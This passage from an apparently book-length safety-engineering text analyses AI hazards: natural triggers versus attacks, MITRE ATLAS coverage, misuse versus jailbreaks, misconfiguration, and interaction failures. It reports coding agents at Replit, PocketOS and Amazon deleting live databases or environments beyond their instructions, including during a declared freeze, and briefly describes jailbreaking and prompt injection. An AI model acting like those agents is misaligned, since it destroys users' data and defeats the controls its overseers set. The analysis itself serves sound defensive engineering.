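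People copied the files into 237 repositories on GitHub, and one person translated them into Japanese. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the package name in January 2026 before an attacker could. After the usual burst of automated downloads on the first day, the package continued to get one to four downloads a day. He attributes these to agents following the skills, since downloads of an unused package normally fall to zero.

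The numbers are tiny, and a few of the downloads could have come from curious people. The case also differs from the technician's note because the skills were meant as instructions to agents and only the package name was wrong. But it shows that a harmless error in a text file can cause an action on somebody's computer even when no attacker wrote any of the text.

### How often a fleet meets a trigger

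An attack on a car requires somebody with a motive, the skill and an opportunity. A natural trigger requires only that the car drive far enough:

Expected encounters = distance driven × encounters per kilometre

If a car meets a certain trigger once in a million kilometres, a fleet that drives a billion kilometres will meet it about 1,000 times. Perhaps one encounter in 100 happens with a lorry too close behind to stop, which would make ten of them dangerous. The one-in-a-million rate is only illustrative, but a test programme could miss a trigger that rare. If encounters are independent, a test of a million kilometres has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of containing none. Three million kilometres would reduce that to 5%.

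Removing one trigger may not help much. The total of one encounter per million kilometres could come from 1,000 different triggers, each met once per billion kilometres. Developers who fixed the failures triggered by the moon, the flag and the billboard would then prevent only 0.3% of all such failures.

Deliberate attacks may still be more dangerous than natural triggers. If 1,000 of the fleet's cars pass a junction every day, one altered sign there produces 1,000 encounters a day. An attacker can also choose the junction where a mistake would do the most harm. The argument about natural triggers is strongest for large fleets in places where few people have a reason to attack.

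If a trigger occurs once per million kilometres driven, a warehouse with 20 forklifts that each drive 25 km a day would encounter it about once in five and a half years. Across the 10,000 such forklifts that the manufacturer has in service, it would occur about every four days. The warehouse is therefore unlikely to learn about the trigger from its own records, and the manufacturer should collect near-miss reports from all its customers.

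### Deleting the attacker from an entry

MITRE's Craft Adversarial Data entry gives the example of an image that a model misclassifies but a person still recognises. Most ImageNet-A photographs fit that description, and they fall outside the technique only because nobody modified them. An engineer reading an entry like this can therefore ask whether the same input could arise by chance, without an attacker.

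| ATLAS entry | Without the attacker | Can an engineer reuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual Modification | Dirt or tape covers part of a sign | Yes, if ordinary wear could make the same change |
| White-Box Optimization | Chance produces a calculated pattern | Seldom |
| LLM Prompt Injection | An agent obeys a technician's note | Yes for plain sentences, but not for calculated strings of characters |
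| Publish Hallucinated Entities | An installation fails | No, because somebody has to register the name |

A simple example shows why the patterns attackers calculate seldom occur by chance. Suppose a detector multiplies each of a picture's 10,000 pixels by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results, and reports a person if the total is above zero. A picture of a worker has a total of 1,000. An attacker who knows the weights can hide the worker by changing the brightness of 1,000 pixels by one step each, always in the direction that lowers the total.

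Now suppose random noise moves every pixel up or down by one step. Most of the changes cancel out, so the total typically moves by about √10,000, or 100. The noise would have to move the total ten times as much to hide the worker. That happens less than once in 10²³ pictures, which is more pictures than any fleet will ever record.

Unlike random noise, real clothes and shadows change large areas together. Suppose a second detector has the same weights within each of ten blocks of 1,000 pixels, and a jacket makes each block one step lighter or darker at random. The total then falls by at least 1,000 in 38% of cases. Both detectors are equally easy to attack, but only the second is likely to fail by accident. An engineer who reads about a successful attack therefore needs to know whether it relied on fine detail or on broad areas of colour and shape.

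The ImageNet-A results also suggest that the problems posed by attacks and by ordinary inputs overlap only partly. A ResNet-50 trained to resist calculated changes was half a percentage point less accurate on natural photographs than one without that training, a difference of about 37 of the 7,500 pictures. A manufacturer that has made its detector resistant to attacks still has to test it on ordinary clothing.

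Hendrycks and colleagues' filter would also work in a warehouse. The engineer could run the detector on months of recordings, keep the moments when the lidar registered an object but the detector reported nobody, and have a person check them for workers. This would not reveal failures caused by jackets that nobody has worn to work yet, so it is also worth disconnecting the forklift's drive motor and walking past it in some patterned jackets.

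## Harmful use of AI systems that work as designed

Someone can still use a forklift to do harm even if it detects every worker, whatever jacket they wear. Suppose an employee with a grudge orders the forklifts to stack pallets in front of a fire exit. The forklifts avoid everyone on the way and leave the pallets where the order specified. No part of the system has failed, but the blocked exit could trap people in a fire.

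Harmful use of an AI system counts as misuse here if the system does what its developers built it to do, the user bypasses no safeguards, and the harm follows from the user's purpose. The last condition excludes unintended harm to users, such as the dieting tips that the chatbot Tessa gave to people with eating disorders.

### Jailbreaks and careless use

Jailbreaking defeats a safeguard. If the warehouse's agent refuses orders to block an exit, the employee might try to convince it that the exit has moved. If that works, the agent has a flaw that somebody can report and the developer can try to fix. A chatbot that writes a polite email for a fraudster has no such flaw, because it writes polite emails for everybody.

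Product safety uses a broader term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. It includes carelessness, such as leaving pallets by the exit because it is the nearest free space.

| What happens | Safeguard defeated? | Harmful purpose? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee with a grudge orders pallets in front of the exit | No | Yes | Misuse |
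| The same employee tricks an agent that refuses such orders | Yes | Yes | Jailbreak |
| A tired employee leaves pallets there for convenience | No | No | Careless use |

All three block the exit equally well, so a safety engineer has to deal with all of them, though the remedies differ. A painted line on the floor may be enough for the tired employee, but the one with a grudge will ignore it.

The boundary between misuse and jailbreaking also moves whenever a developer adds a safeguard. Once the agent refuses to block exits, the same employee needs a jailbreak to do the same thing. A request that requires a jailbreak on one chatbot may be ordinary use of an unrestricted one, which makes counts of misuse hard to compare between products.

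### Why attack catalogues tend to miss misuse

The employee with the pallets only gives a valid order from their own account, which compromises nothing. Cunningham and Dotter describe ATLAS as covering techniques "targeting AI-enabled systems", but this employee is targeting the employer and the people in the building.

The victim often has no connection with the AI system. A voter who hears a recording of a politician's cloned voice can't tell which company's software made it, and the company may have seen only an ordinary request for a recording. Each has only part of the evidence, so the case is likely to be lost early in the process of recording incidents.

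There may also be no vulnerability to report. A researcher who finds that a coding tool leaks secret keys can report the leak to the vendor, but a music generator is meant to make music, so finding that it can do so would not earn a bug bounty.

Most of these harmful uses are missing because they fall outside the catalogue's scope. Better reporting would supply more cases, but MITRE would still have to decide that they belonged in a catalogue of attacks on AI.

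### What news reports showed in 2023 and 2024

In an early attempt to measure misuse, researchers at Google DeepMind, Jigsaw and Google.org analysed 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024 (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Misuse*). They found the cases with a tool that searches social media, blogs and news sites, and with a separate manual search.

Their definition is wider than the test above because it covers both attacks on generative AI and deliberate harmful use of it. It excludes accidents and malfunctions with no discernible actor. In nearly nine out of ten cases in the study, people exploited what the AI could do instead of attacking it. Most cases required little technical skill. The most common goals were influencing public opinion (27%), making money from products and services (21%) and fraud (18%).

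The difference is even larger without the research demonstrations. In its breakdown by goal, the team counted 249 uses of tactics, because one case can involve several. Thirty of these were attacks on AI systems, and researchers carried out 28 of them. Of the 212 uses outside research, only two, or about 1%, were attacks. One involved a tool that lets artists alter their pictures to damage any model trained on them without permission, and the other involved an uncensored chatbot.

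| | Used the AI's capabilities | Attacked the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research demonstrations | 9 | 28 |
| All other goals | 210 | 2 |

The 1% is almost certainly an underestimate of real attacks. News outlets prefer sensational stories, so they are more likely to report a faked recording of a politician than a stolen dataset. Marchal and colleagues warn that jailbreaks and other attacks may go unreported and that companies may keep them private.

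Not all of the other 210 uses meet the stricter test for misuse either. They include sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, which most developers forbid, so some of the people who made them may have had to bypass a safeguard. The study supports the claim that most reported harm required no sophisticated attack, but it can't show how much of that harm occurred without anyone bypassing a safeguard.

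Other cases are doubtful because the purpose was arguably good. In February 2024, two activist groups used AI to recreate the voices of people killed in school shootings, to press Congress to act on gun violence. Marchal and colleagues include such cases because the dead cannot consent. An engineer listing "harmful purposes" in advance would have to decide whether to include them too.

### Evidence since then

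AI companies can read what their users ask for, so their threat reports can describe misuse that journalists can't see. In August 2025, Anthropic described North Korean operatives who had used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at American companies under false identities. Much of what they asked for, such as help with coding tests and everyday programming, would have been unremarkable from anyone else. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up old methods.

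These reports cover only the users whom the companies caught and chose to write about. They also mix misuse with jailbreaking. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of banned users may include many whose users had to trick the model first.

Deezer, a music streaming service with no access to the prompts, provides better figures for one kind of misuse. It pays royalties according to how often people play each track, so a fraudster can upload tracks and have automated accounts play them. AI makes this easier by producing enough songs to spread the plays across. A million false plays of one unknown song look suspicious, but 100 plays each of 10,000 songs may not.

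*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer found up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. In October 2026, nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks were arriving every day. The music generators presumably worked as intended, and the songs themselves may contain nothing objectionable.

The 85% needs a baseline. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* gives the fraudulent share of all streams on Deezer in 2025 as 8%. AI-generated tracks account for between 1% and 3% of streams, so their share of the fraud is roughly:

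0.85 × 1% / 8% ≈ 11%, up to 0.85 × 3% / 8% ≈ 32%

AI-generated tracks were far more likely to attract fraudulent streams, but even on Deezer's highest figure, at least two thirds of fraudulent streams were of other music.

Wendel also writes that the main purpose of uploading these tracks is fraud. That doesn't follow from the 85%, which is a share of streams. A few fraudsters with many automated accounts could produce most of the plays even if most uploaders were hobbyists with no audience. Deezer also sells its detection technology, so it benefits if the problem looks large. It is still well placed to count false plays, because it has to decide which plays to pay for.

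### What ATLAS includes

ATLAS does cover some misuse. Release 2026.07 includes a sub-technique called Generative AI, for attackers who obtain a model "to assist them in various steps of their operation". The entry covers models that attackers may need to jailbreak, models with no restrictions, and models that sellers advertise for crime. MITRE rates the sub-technique as realized.

ATLAS even has a case study of a product made for misuse. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks found criminals selling ProKYC, a deepfake kit for getting past the identity checks that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges run on new customers. The kit produces a false identity document and a video of a matching face. MITRE had added the case by release 5.1.0.

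These entries are mostly steps in attacks on something else:

| ATLAS entry | How the attacker uses AI | What the attacker is trying to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Gets help with later steps | The target of those steps |
| Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM | Has a chatbot talk somebody into revealing a password | The system that the password opens |
| ProKYC case study | Makes a false document and video | An account behind an identity check |
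| Deepfake-Assisted Phishing | Imitates a trusted person's voice or face | A system, or simply the victim's money |

The last entry is a real exception. MITRE defines phishing as a way to gain access to victims' systems, but this sub-technique also covers persuading people to transfer funds, which can be done without breaking into a computer. Its references include a romance scam that used a deepfake of the actor Jason Momoa. MITRE added the entry in April 2026, more than two years after the $25 million fraud against Arup, which Marchal and colleagues had already included in their collection of cases.

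An older entry, External Harms, still excludes most misuse because it covers adversaries who "abuse their access to a victim system" to cause harm elsewhere. A subscriber who generates 10,000 songs with a paid account is not yet abusing access to a victim system. The same distinction appears in ATT&CK, whose October 2026 release added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. That breach belongs in the catalogue because somebody used the AI to break into other computers.

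These entries are useful to a bank that wants to protect its identity check. They are less useful to the developer of a voice-cloning product, who would learn that criminals clone voices but not which product features make that easy. MITRE's separate Fight Fraud Framework describes how fraudsters behave and is a more natural place for false streams and romance scams.

A list of harmful content like Chang and colleagues' would not cover these cases either, because the fraudsters on Deezer need only ordinary songs and the employee with the pallets needs only an ordinary delivery.

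### Who should analyse misuse

The case for making this analysis the developer's job is that one change to a model protects everyone who might encounter its output. A bank can warn its own customers about cloned voices, but the company that sells the cloning software can require proof that the speaker agreed. Developers can also see patterns across many users, as Anthropic's bans show. Developers who plan to release a model's weights for download have to do the analysis beforehand, because they can't recall the copies. The European Union's AI Act already requires this in part, since providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

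Developers usually cannot see the purpose of a request. Suppose one voice-cloning request in 10,000 is for fraud, and a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly blocking 1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it stops 90 frauds and blocks about 10,000 honest requests, or 111 for every fraud stopped. A developer might accept that ratio when filtering requests for help with a weapon, but is unlikely to accept it for birthday messages.

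Deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, know more about the setting than its developer does. A warehouse knows where its fire exits are, which the forklift's manufacturer can't be expected to know. It also decides who may give orders, keeps the logs and can notice that somebody has sent 40 pallets to an odd place. This is a strong argument for relying on deployers to prevent misuse when they are separate from the developer. It doesn't help when a fraudster subscribes directly to the developer's own service, or when the deployer itself has a harmful purpose.

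Others would leave misuse out of both analyses. They argue that hazard analysis is about systems behaving unsafely, and a system that did as its user asked has behaved correctly. On this view, the harm is caused by a person's free choice, which is a matter for the police. An analysis that included every malicious use of a useful tool would never end, and much of what stops the harm is outside the developer's or deployer's control. Deezer, for example, neither built nor deployed the music generators, but it can remove the reward for false plays by withholding royalties. ProKYC's developers could write an excellent hazard analysis, but they would see the harms it listed as selling points.

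The research partly supports this position. Marchal and colleagues argue that many cases exploit people's reasonable trust in what they see and hear. They argue that these cases need measures aimed at those people, such as teaching them about manipulation before they encounter it. But they think limits on particular capabilities may be justified where the risk is high and other measures are not enough.

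The definition of a hazard does not depend on the cause, so excluding misuse altogether is hard to justify. Considering every possible misuse could make the analysis endless, but each organisation can consider only those it has some means of preventing, detecting or limiting. The manufacturer would then be responsible for letting customers mark areas where forklifts may not leave pallets, and the warehouse would be responsible for marking those areas.

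The same rule applies to developers of music generators. They can't recognise a fraudster's request, but they could easily supply Deezer with examples of their generators' output. Wendel notes that Deezer can extend its detector to almost any similar generator if it has suitable examples.

An engineer can find cases like the fire exit by listing every order an authorised user can give and considering how an employee who wanted to hurt the company could use each one. It also helps to ask a few of the warehouse staff, who know the building and have probably thought about how the system could be misused.

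## Misconfiguration and operating errors

Suppose the forklift's manufacturer lets the warehouse mark areas where forklifts must not leave pallets. If someone marks the wrong door, the forklifts may block the real fire exit, even though nobody meant any harm and every part of the system works. This is a misconfiguration, one of a wider class of errors in which people set up, connect, update or run working components incorrectly.

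Correcting the setup fixes a misconfiguration without changing the model or the machine. Redrawing the area would be enough to clear the exit. By contrast, a detector that was not trained on the new vests will miss them however carefully the warehouse configures it.

Some wrong settings are exposures, which let an attacker in, such as a fleet control page that anyone on the internet can open. Others are unsafe settings, which can hurt somebody with no attacker present, as the misplaced area could. One setting can be both. If the control page lets visitors change the speed limit, a stranger could raise it on purpose or a new employee could do so by accident.

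### How ATLAS records exposures

ATLAS includes exposures, but its case studies follow whoever finds them. In release 5.1.0, MITRE describes three.

| Case | Setting | Technique in the first step | Actor named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Anyone could register for a private code repository | Establish Accounts | Researchers at spiderSilk |
| Ray clusters | No login, and default settings that could expose the cluster to the internet | Active Scanning | "Ray" |
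| Container registries | Private software stores open to the internet | Search Application Repositories | Trend Micro |

Clearview's repository had a password, but a faulty server setting let any visitor create an account. The repository contained working credentials, copies of the company's apps, and keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples. MITRE labels the first step by what the visitor did and mentions the faulty setting only in the text beneath the label.

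Ray runs any job that someone on its network submits, without checking who they are. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, received reports of five weaknesses and fixed four. It says the fifth, the missing login, is a design decision because customers should run Ray on a safe network. The attacks that Oligo discovered exploited this disputed weakness, and Oligo valued the compromised machines at nearly $1 billion. MITRE lists the actor in these attacks as "Ray", the name of the software, presumably by mistake.

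Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed registries, and outsiders could write to about 70% of them. The researchers downloaded more than 20,000 software packages, which contained 1,453 different AI models, including some for recognising faces or objects. An attacker could have replaced a model with an altered version under the same name, and a company's systems could have installed it if they fetched updates automatically.

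The registry case comes closest to measuring how common a bad setting is, because the researchers searched for the setting itself. But MITRE does not say how many registries had correct settings, so the count of 8,000 does not give an error rate.

Clearview's server was already open before spiderSilk's researchers registered. Catalogues miss such exposures until someone finds and reports them, which is a recording gap. Unsafe settings are a scope gap because they can do harm without an adversary.

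### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

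| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discarded the record of her movement |
| 1.2 seconds | The system identified an emergency and began a one-second pause, with no braking and no alert |
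| 0.2 seconds | The pause ended, an alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator took the steering wheel, with the car moving at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The classification errors were software faults that no setting would have fixed, but the car failed to brake because of choices about how to run it. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to react. Even after the pause, the system would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

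The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber therefore had a technical reason to disable Volvo's braking, but did not fully replace it.

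A rough calculation shows how much the pause mattered. When Uber's system identified the emergency, the car was moving at 43 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22 m from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². Braking that hard for the whole distance would have reduced the speed at impact to:

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s, or 18 mph

But Uber also capped the rate of increase in braking at 5 m/s³, so going from zero to the full 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. Removing the pause alone would therefore have made only a modest difference, and the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

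Volvo's system would probably have helped much more. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, and its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

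The operator, who was the last safeguard, spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber later made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving, so the two systems could be made to work together.

### Agents with too much access

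An AI agent's permissions are also settings, and they determine how much damage a mistaken command can do, including a command that goes beyond the agent's instructions.

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit and had declared a freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that rolling the system back would not restore the data, but he managed to recover it.

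Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page mentions that the agent was repeatedly told not to make changes. The agent evidently kept its access to the live database during the freeze, so the freeze depended on the agent following those instructions. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores instructions.

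A similar deletion in April 2026 has better technical documentation because the hosting company Railway published its own account. An agent was working for PocketOS, whose customers are car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent's task involved a staging environment, a copy of a system for trying out changes. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the live database.

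The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. The backups also disappeared from view. Railway recovered the data, and by 1 May it had extended the 48-hour delay to the API, as Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes.

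Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server erased months of work that could not be easily recovered.

In December 2025, an outage affected a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes a disagreement over whether to blame the AI agent or its access. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and re-create an environment. Amazon blamed user error, arguing that the same misconfigured role could have caused the problem with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo replied that an agent made the error in this case, even if a person could have made it too.

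Excessive access is more dangerous when its user works faster. If one command in a million destroyed live data, a person who typed 100 commands a day would cause such a loss about once every 27 years. An agent that issued 5,000 a day with the same error rate would cause one about every 200 days. A company that gives an agent an employee's old permissions therefore increases the risk, even if the agent is just as careful as the employee.

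Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large, and the count does not show how many agents worked without incident.

### Errors particular to machine learning

Ordinary software often stops or reports an error when misconfigured. A model usually produces an answer from any input of the right size, so a wrong setting can go unnoticed. Any of four such errors could keep the forklift from stopping for a person in its path.

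Preprocessing, which converts raw data into the form a model expects, can differ between training and use. For example, a digital picture stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue. If developers trained a forklift's person detector on pictures in that order, but the forklift's new camera software supplies blue first, the detector receives an orange vest as bright blue. No error message appears, because the picture has the right dimensions and every value is valid. The detector may still find most people, which makes the fault harder to notice. Running a few stored pictures through both the training software and the forklift's software, and comparing the results, would expose it.

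**The wrong model version.** Suppose the manufacturer retrains the detector to recognise the new vests, and the miss rate falls from 30% to 1%. The warehouse updates all 20 forklifts, but a technician later repairs one and restores its software from an old backup. If everyone wears the new vests, the average miss rate across the fleet is:

(19 × 1% + 1 × 30%) / 20 = 2.45%

One forklift misses almost a third of the people it encounters, even though the average looks tolerable. Each forklift should report its model version when it starts, and the control system should keep it parked if the version is wrong.

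**An alert threshold left at its default.** A detector gives each possible person a score, and the forklift brakes if the score exceeds a threshold. Many software tools use 0.5 unless somebody changes it. If the score is the true probability p that a person is there, braking is the better choice when the expected harm of driving on exceeds the expected cost of stopping for nothing:

p × H > (1 − p) × S, which means p > S / (S + H)

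With the default threshold of 0.5, the forklift brakes only when the estimated probability that somebody is in the way exceeds 50%. That threshold is right only if hitting a person is exactly as bad as stopping unnecessarily. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad, the forklift should brake at any probability above about 0.1%. With the default, it would drive on despite a 40% chance that somebody was in the way.

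The formula alone cannot determine the right threshold, because scores are often poor estimates of probability. A very low threshold could also cause so many false alarms that a supervisor switches off the automatic stop. The warehouse has to test several thresholds on its own recordings, but if it keeps the default, nobody has weighed missed detections against false alarms at all.

A technician may switch off a forklift's automatic stop to test the detector without constant interruptions, then forget to switch it back on. If technicians switch off the stop 100 times a year across the fleet and forget once in 200 times, a forklift will return to work without it about once every two years. With yearly inspections of the setting, that forklift will run unprotected for six months on average. If the override expires after an hour, the forklift will run unprotected for less than an hour, even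 if technicians forget just as often.

### What to write in the hazard log

Safety engineers keep a hazard log, a record of each known hazard with its causes and remedies. When a wrong setting contributes to a hazard, they could record the setting, the missing check that would have caught it, or the design that made the error easy to make.

| Case | Setting | Missing check | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
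| Tempe | Volvo's emergency braking was off | No alert to the operator when Uber's system paused its braking | The brake module could not rank competing commands |
| Replit | The agent could change live data | Nothing enforced the freeze | Development work could reach the live database |
| PocketOS | The token covered the whole account | Deletion took effect at once | The process for creating a token did not make narrower access obvious |
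| Forklift after testing | The automatic stop was off | Nobody tested it before the forklift returned to work | The override never expired |

If the log records the setting, a technician knows exactly what to correct and may need only a minute to do it. But the log would then list each forgotten setting as a separate problem, and its readers would tend to blame whoever touched the system last. If PocketOS replaced the old token with one that had the same broad access, the new token could cause another deletion.

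A check protects against errors that nobody has listed. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, protects against a runaway script or a tired employee as well as an agent. Changing the design can prevent the error for every customer, but it usually takes longer, and the user may not be able to do it. Railway added the delay within about a week, but in its account of the deletion it promised only to look again at how customers create tokens. The warehouse can test its forklifts every morning, but it needs the manufacturer to make the override expire.

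Organisations also have an incentive to record causes for which someone else is responsible. Anyscale points to its customers' networks, and Amazon points to the user who set the permissions. Even an independent investigation can direct attention away from a setting. In its probable cause statement, the NTSB names the operator's distraction and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The deactivated Volvo braking appears in the separate findings, so an engineer who copied only the probable cause statement into a log would leave it out.

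The best solution is to make the hazard the main log entry, for example "forklift can move with its automatic stop off", and to list the setting, the check and the design beneath it, each with a named person responsible. This makes the log longer, and recording every possible wrong setting this way would be excessive, but a good check can cover many settings in one entry. The entry should stay open until somebody has improved the check or the design, because the same error can recur if only the setting is corrected.

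The check must also suit the kind of loss. A 48-hour delay works for a database because Railway can cancel the deletion, but nobody can undo a collision. The forklift's software should therefore test the automatic stop at the start of each shift and keep the drive motor off until the stop passes.

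## Hazards that arise between components

A forklift can pass a test of its automatic stop every morning and still hit somebody, because the danger may come from how working parts combine. Suppose three suppliers each guarantee a maximum delay for their component. The person detector confirms a person within 0.3 seconds, the wireless network delivers the warning within 0.15 seconds, and a security gateway that rejects forged messages takes at most 0.1 seconds. Even if every component meets its limit, the forklift can take up to 0.55 seconds to start braking. If a person steps out 2 m ahead, the forklift must start braking within half a second to stop in time, so in the worst case it hits the person at about 0.6 m/s.

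This is an interaction hazard because every component meets its own specification but the combination is unsafe. Retesting any of the three parts individually would find no fault.

### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson built the theory behind STPA around accidents of this kind. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, calls for accident models that go beyond assigning blame. Her model is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and the website Psych Safety summarises the paper under the same title. The argument runs roughly as follows:

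1. Engineers traditionally treat an accident as a chain of events, in which one failure leads to the next until somebody gets hurt. They try to break the chain with more reliable parts, or with spares.
2. Where the chain starts is a choice, and usually a convenient one. An account of the Tempe crash could start with the operator's phone, Uber's one-second pause or the decision to switch off Volvo's braking.
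3. Some accidents happen although no component failed. More reliable parts would not prevent them, because the parts already did what their designers specified.
4. Safety is therefore an emergent property, which a whole system has or lacks in a particular setting. Nobody can establish it by examining the parts separately.
5. Engineers should therefore treat safety as a problem of control. They decide which states the system must never enter, then make sure that a device, a person or an organisation keeps it out of them.

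The third premise matters most. One of Leveson's examples is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which help slow the plane, whenever it was in the air. This rule is sensible because reversing the thrust in flight can cause a crash. But the wheels skidded on a film of water, and for several seconds the software did not detect that the plane had landed. The plane ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

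A sceptic can reply that this is just a specification error. Somebody wrote a poor rule for deciding when the aircraft was on the ground, and a better rule would have fixed the problem. The *STPA Primer* partly concedes this, because its definition of component interaction accidents includes those caused by design flaws. After any such accident, an investigator can write down the missing requirement and blame its absence.

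The objection works well for Warsaw, where one rule in one program was arguably wrong, but less well for the forklift. No supplier's limit is wrong by itself, and shortening any of the three by 0.05 seconds would solve the problem. The missing requirement is a limit on the total delay, which no supplier is responsible for. Somebody has to analyse the whole forklift to discover it, which is Leveson's practical point whatever one calls the error. A learned component makes that analysis harder, because its specification may be little more than a score on a test set.

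The magazine Control quotes Leveson's claim that such accidents are becoming more common. This claim is harder to assess because people disagree about what counts as a failure, but her case for new methods does not depend on it. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, she describes the assumptions behind the older tools as no longer complete, which is consistent with the view that ordinary component failures can also cause accidents.

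### Mismatched assumptions

Two components can each follow a sensible rule and still clash. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules and another on Indian conventions. The American copy learned to move right for an emergency vehicle, and the Indian copy learned to move left. When the two had to clear a path for one, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in two of 40.

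The experiment is small, and the models are old and had no chance to agree on a side beforehand. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication between agents to solve many such problems, except where the agents have to decide in a split second. Two forklifts from different manufacturers would have to decide that quickly if they met at a blind corner.

### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's output affects its own later input. Suppose that whenever a share price falls, a trading program sells enough to push it down by a further 30% of that fall. With n such programs, an initial drop of 1% grows to:

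Total fall = 1% / (1 − 0.3n)

One program increases the fall to about 1.4%, so anyone testing a single program would have found it harmless. Two programs increase the fall to 2.5% and three to 10%. With four, each round of selling causes a fall 1.2 times as large as the one before, so the price keeps dropping until something outside the loop stops it.

Real markets also contain buyers, so this exaggerates the danger. But on 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the same time the day before. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. A temporary halt in trading interrupted the loop. A halt doesn't require anyone to know which program is to blame.

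### Two detectors with one weakness

To miss fewer people, an engineer might add a second detector, so that the forklift stops if either one detects someone. If each detector misses one person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters.

A common-cause failure, in which several components fail for one shared reason, makes that figure far too optimistic. Let p be each detector's miss rate and β the fraction of its misses that come from causes affecting both. Then:

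P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.0001 and the independent part is less than 0.000001. The detectors therefore fail together about once in 10,000 encounters, roughly 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The last column is calculated for a warehouse whose forklifts encounter people 1,000 times a day.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both detectors miss a person | In the warehouse |
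|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 encounters | Every 2.7 years |
| 1% | Once in about 91,000 | Every three months |
| 10% | Once in about 9,900 | Every ten days |
| All | Once in 1,000 | Every day |

A third detector with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared failures would affect it too. Reducing the fraction of failures that the detectors share from 10% to 1% makes joint misses about nine times rarer.

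The shared cause could be a base model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt for many products. Hammond and colleagues point out that few organisations can afford to build the most capable ones, so many agents are likely to run on a few similar models. The models' training data also overlap, so two detectors bought from different companies may not be independent. Combining a camera with a different kind of sensor probably helps more, although some attackers can deceive both.

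The one-tenth is only an illustration. An engineer can estimate the real fraction, without waiting for a double failure, by collecting 100 recordings of people whom one detector missed and running the other detector on them. If the misses were independent, the other detector would probably miss none of the 100. If a tenth had a common cause, it would miss about ten. The recordings have to come from a source other than the detectors, such as a person reviewing the video, because searching for moments when the two detectors disagree would leave out the cases in which both failed.

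The calculation also assumes that people encounter the forklifts by chance. An attacker who finds a shared weakness can exploit it every time, so the second detector offers no protection against that attack.

### Safeguards that get in each other's way

Adding one protective system can weaken another. The gateway that protects the forklift from forged messages also uses time that the automatic stop needs. Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking partly because its own radar and Volvo's could have misread each other's signals.

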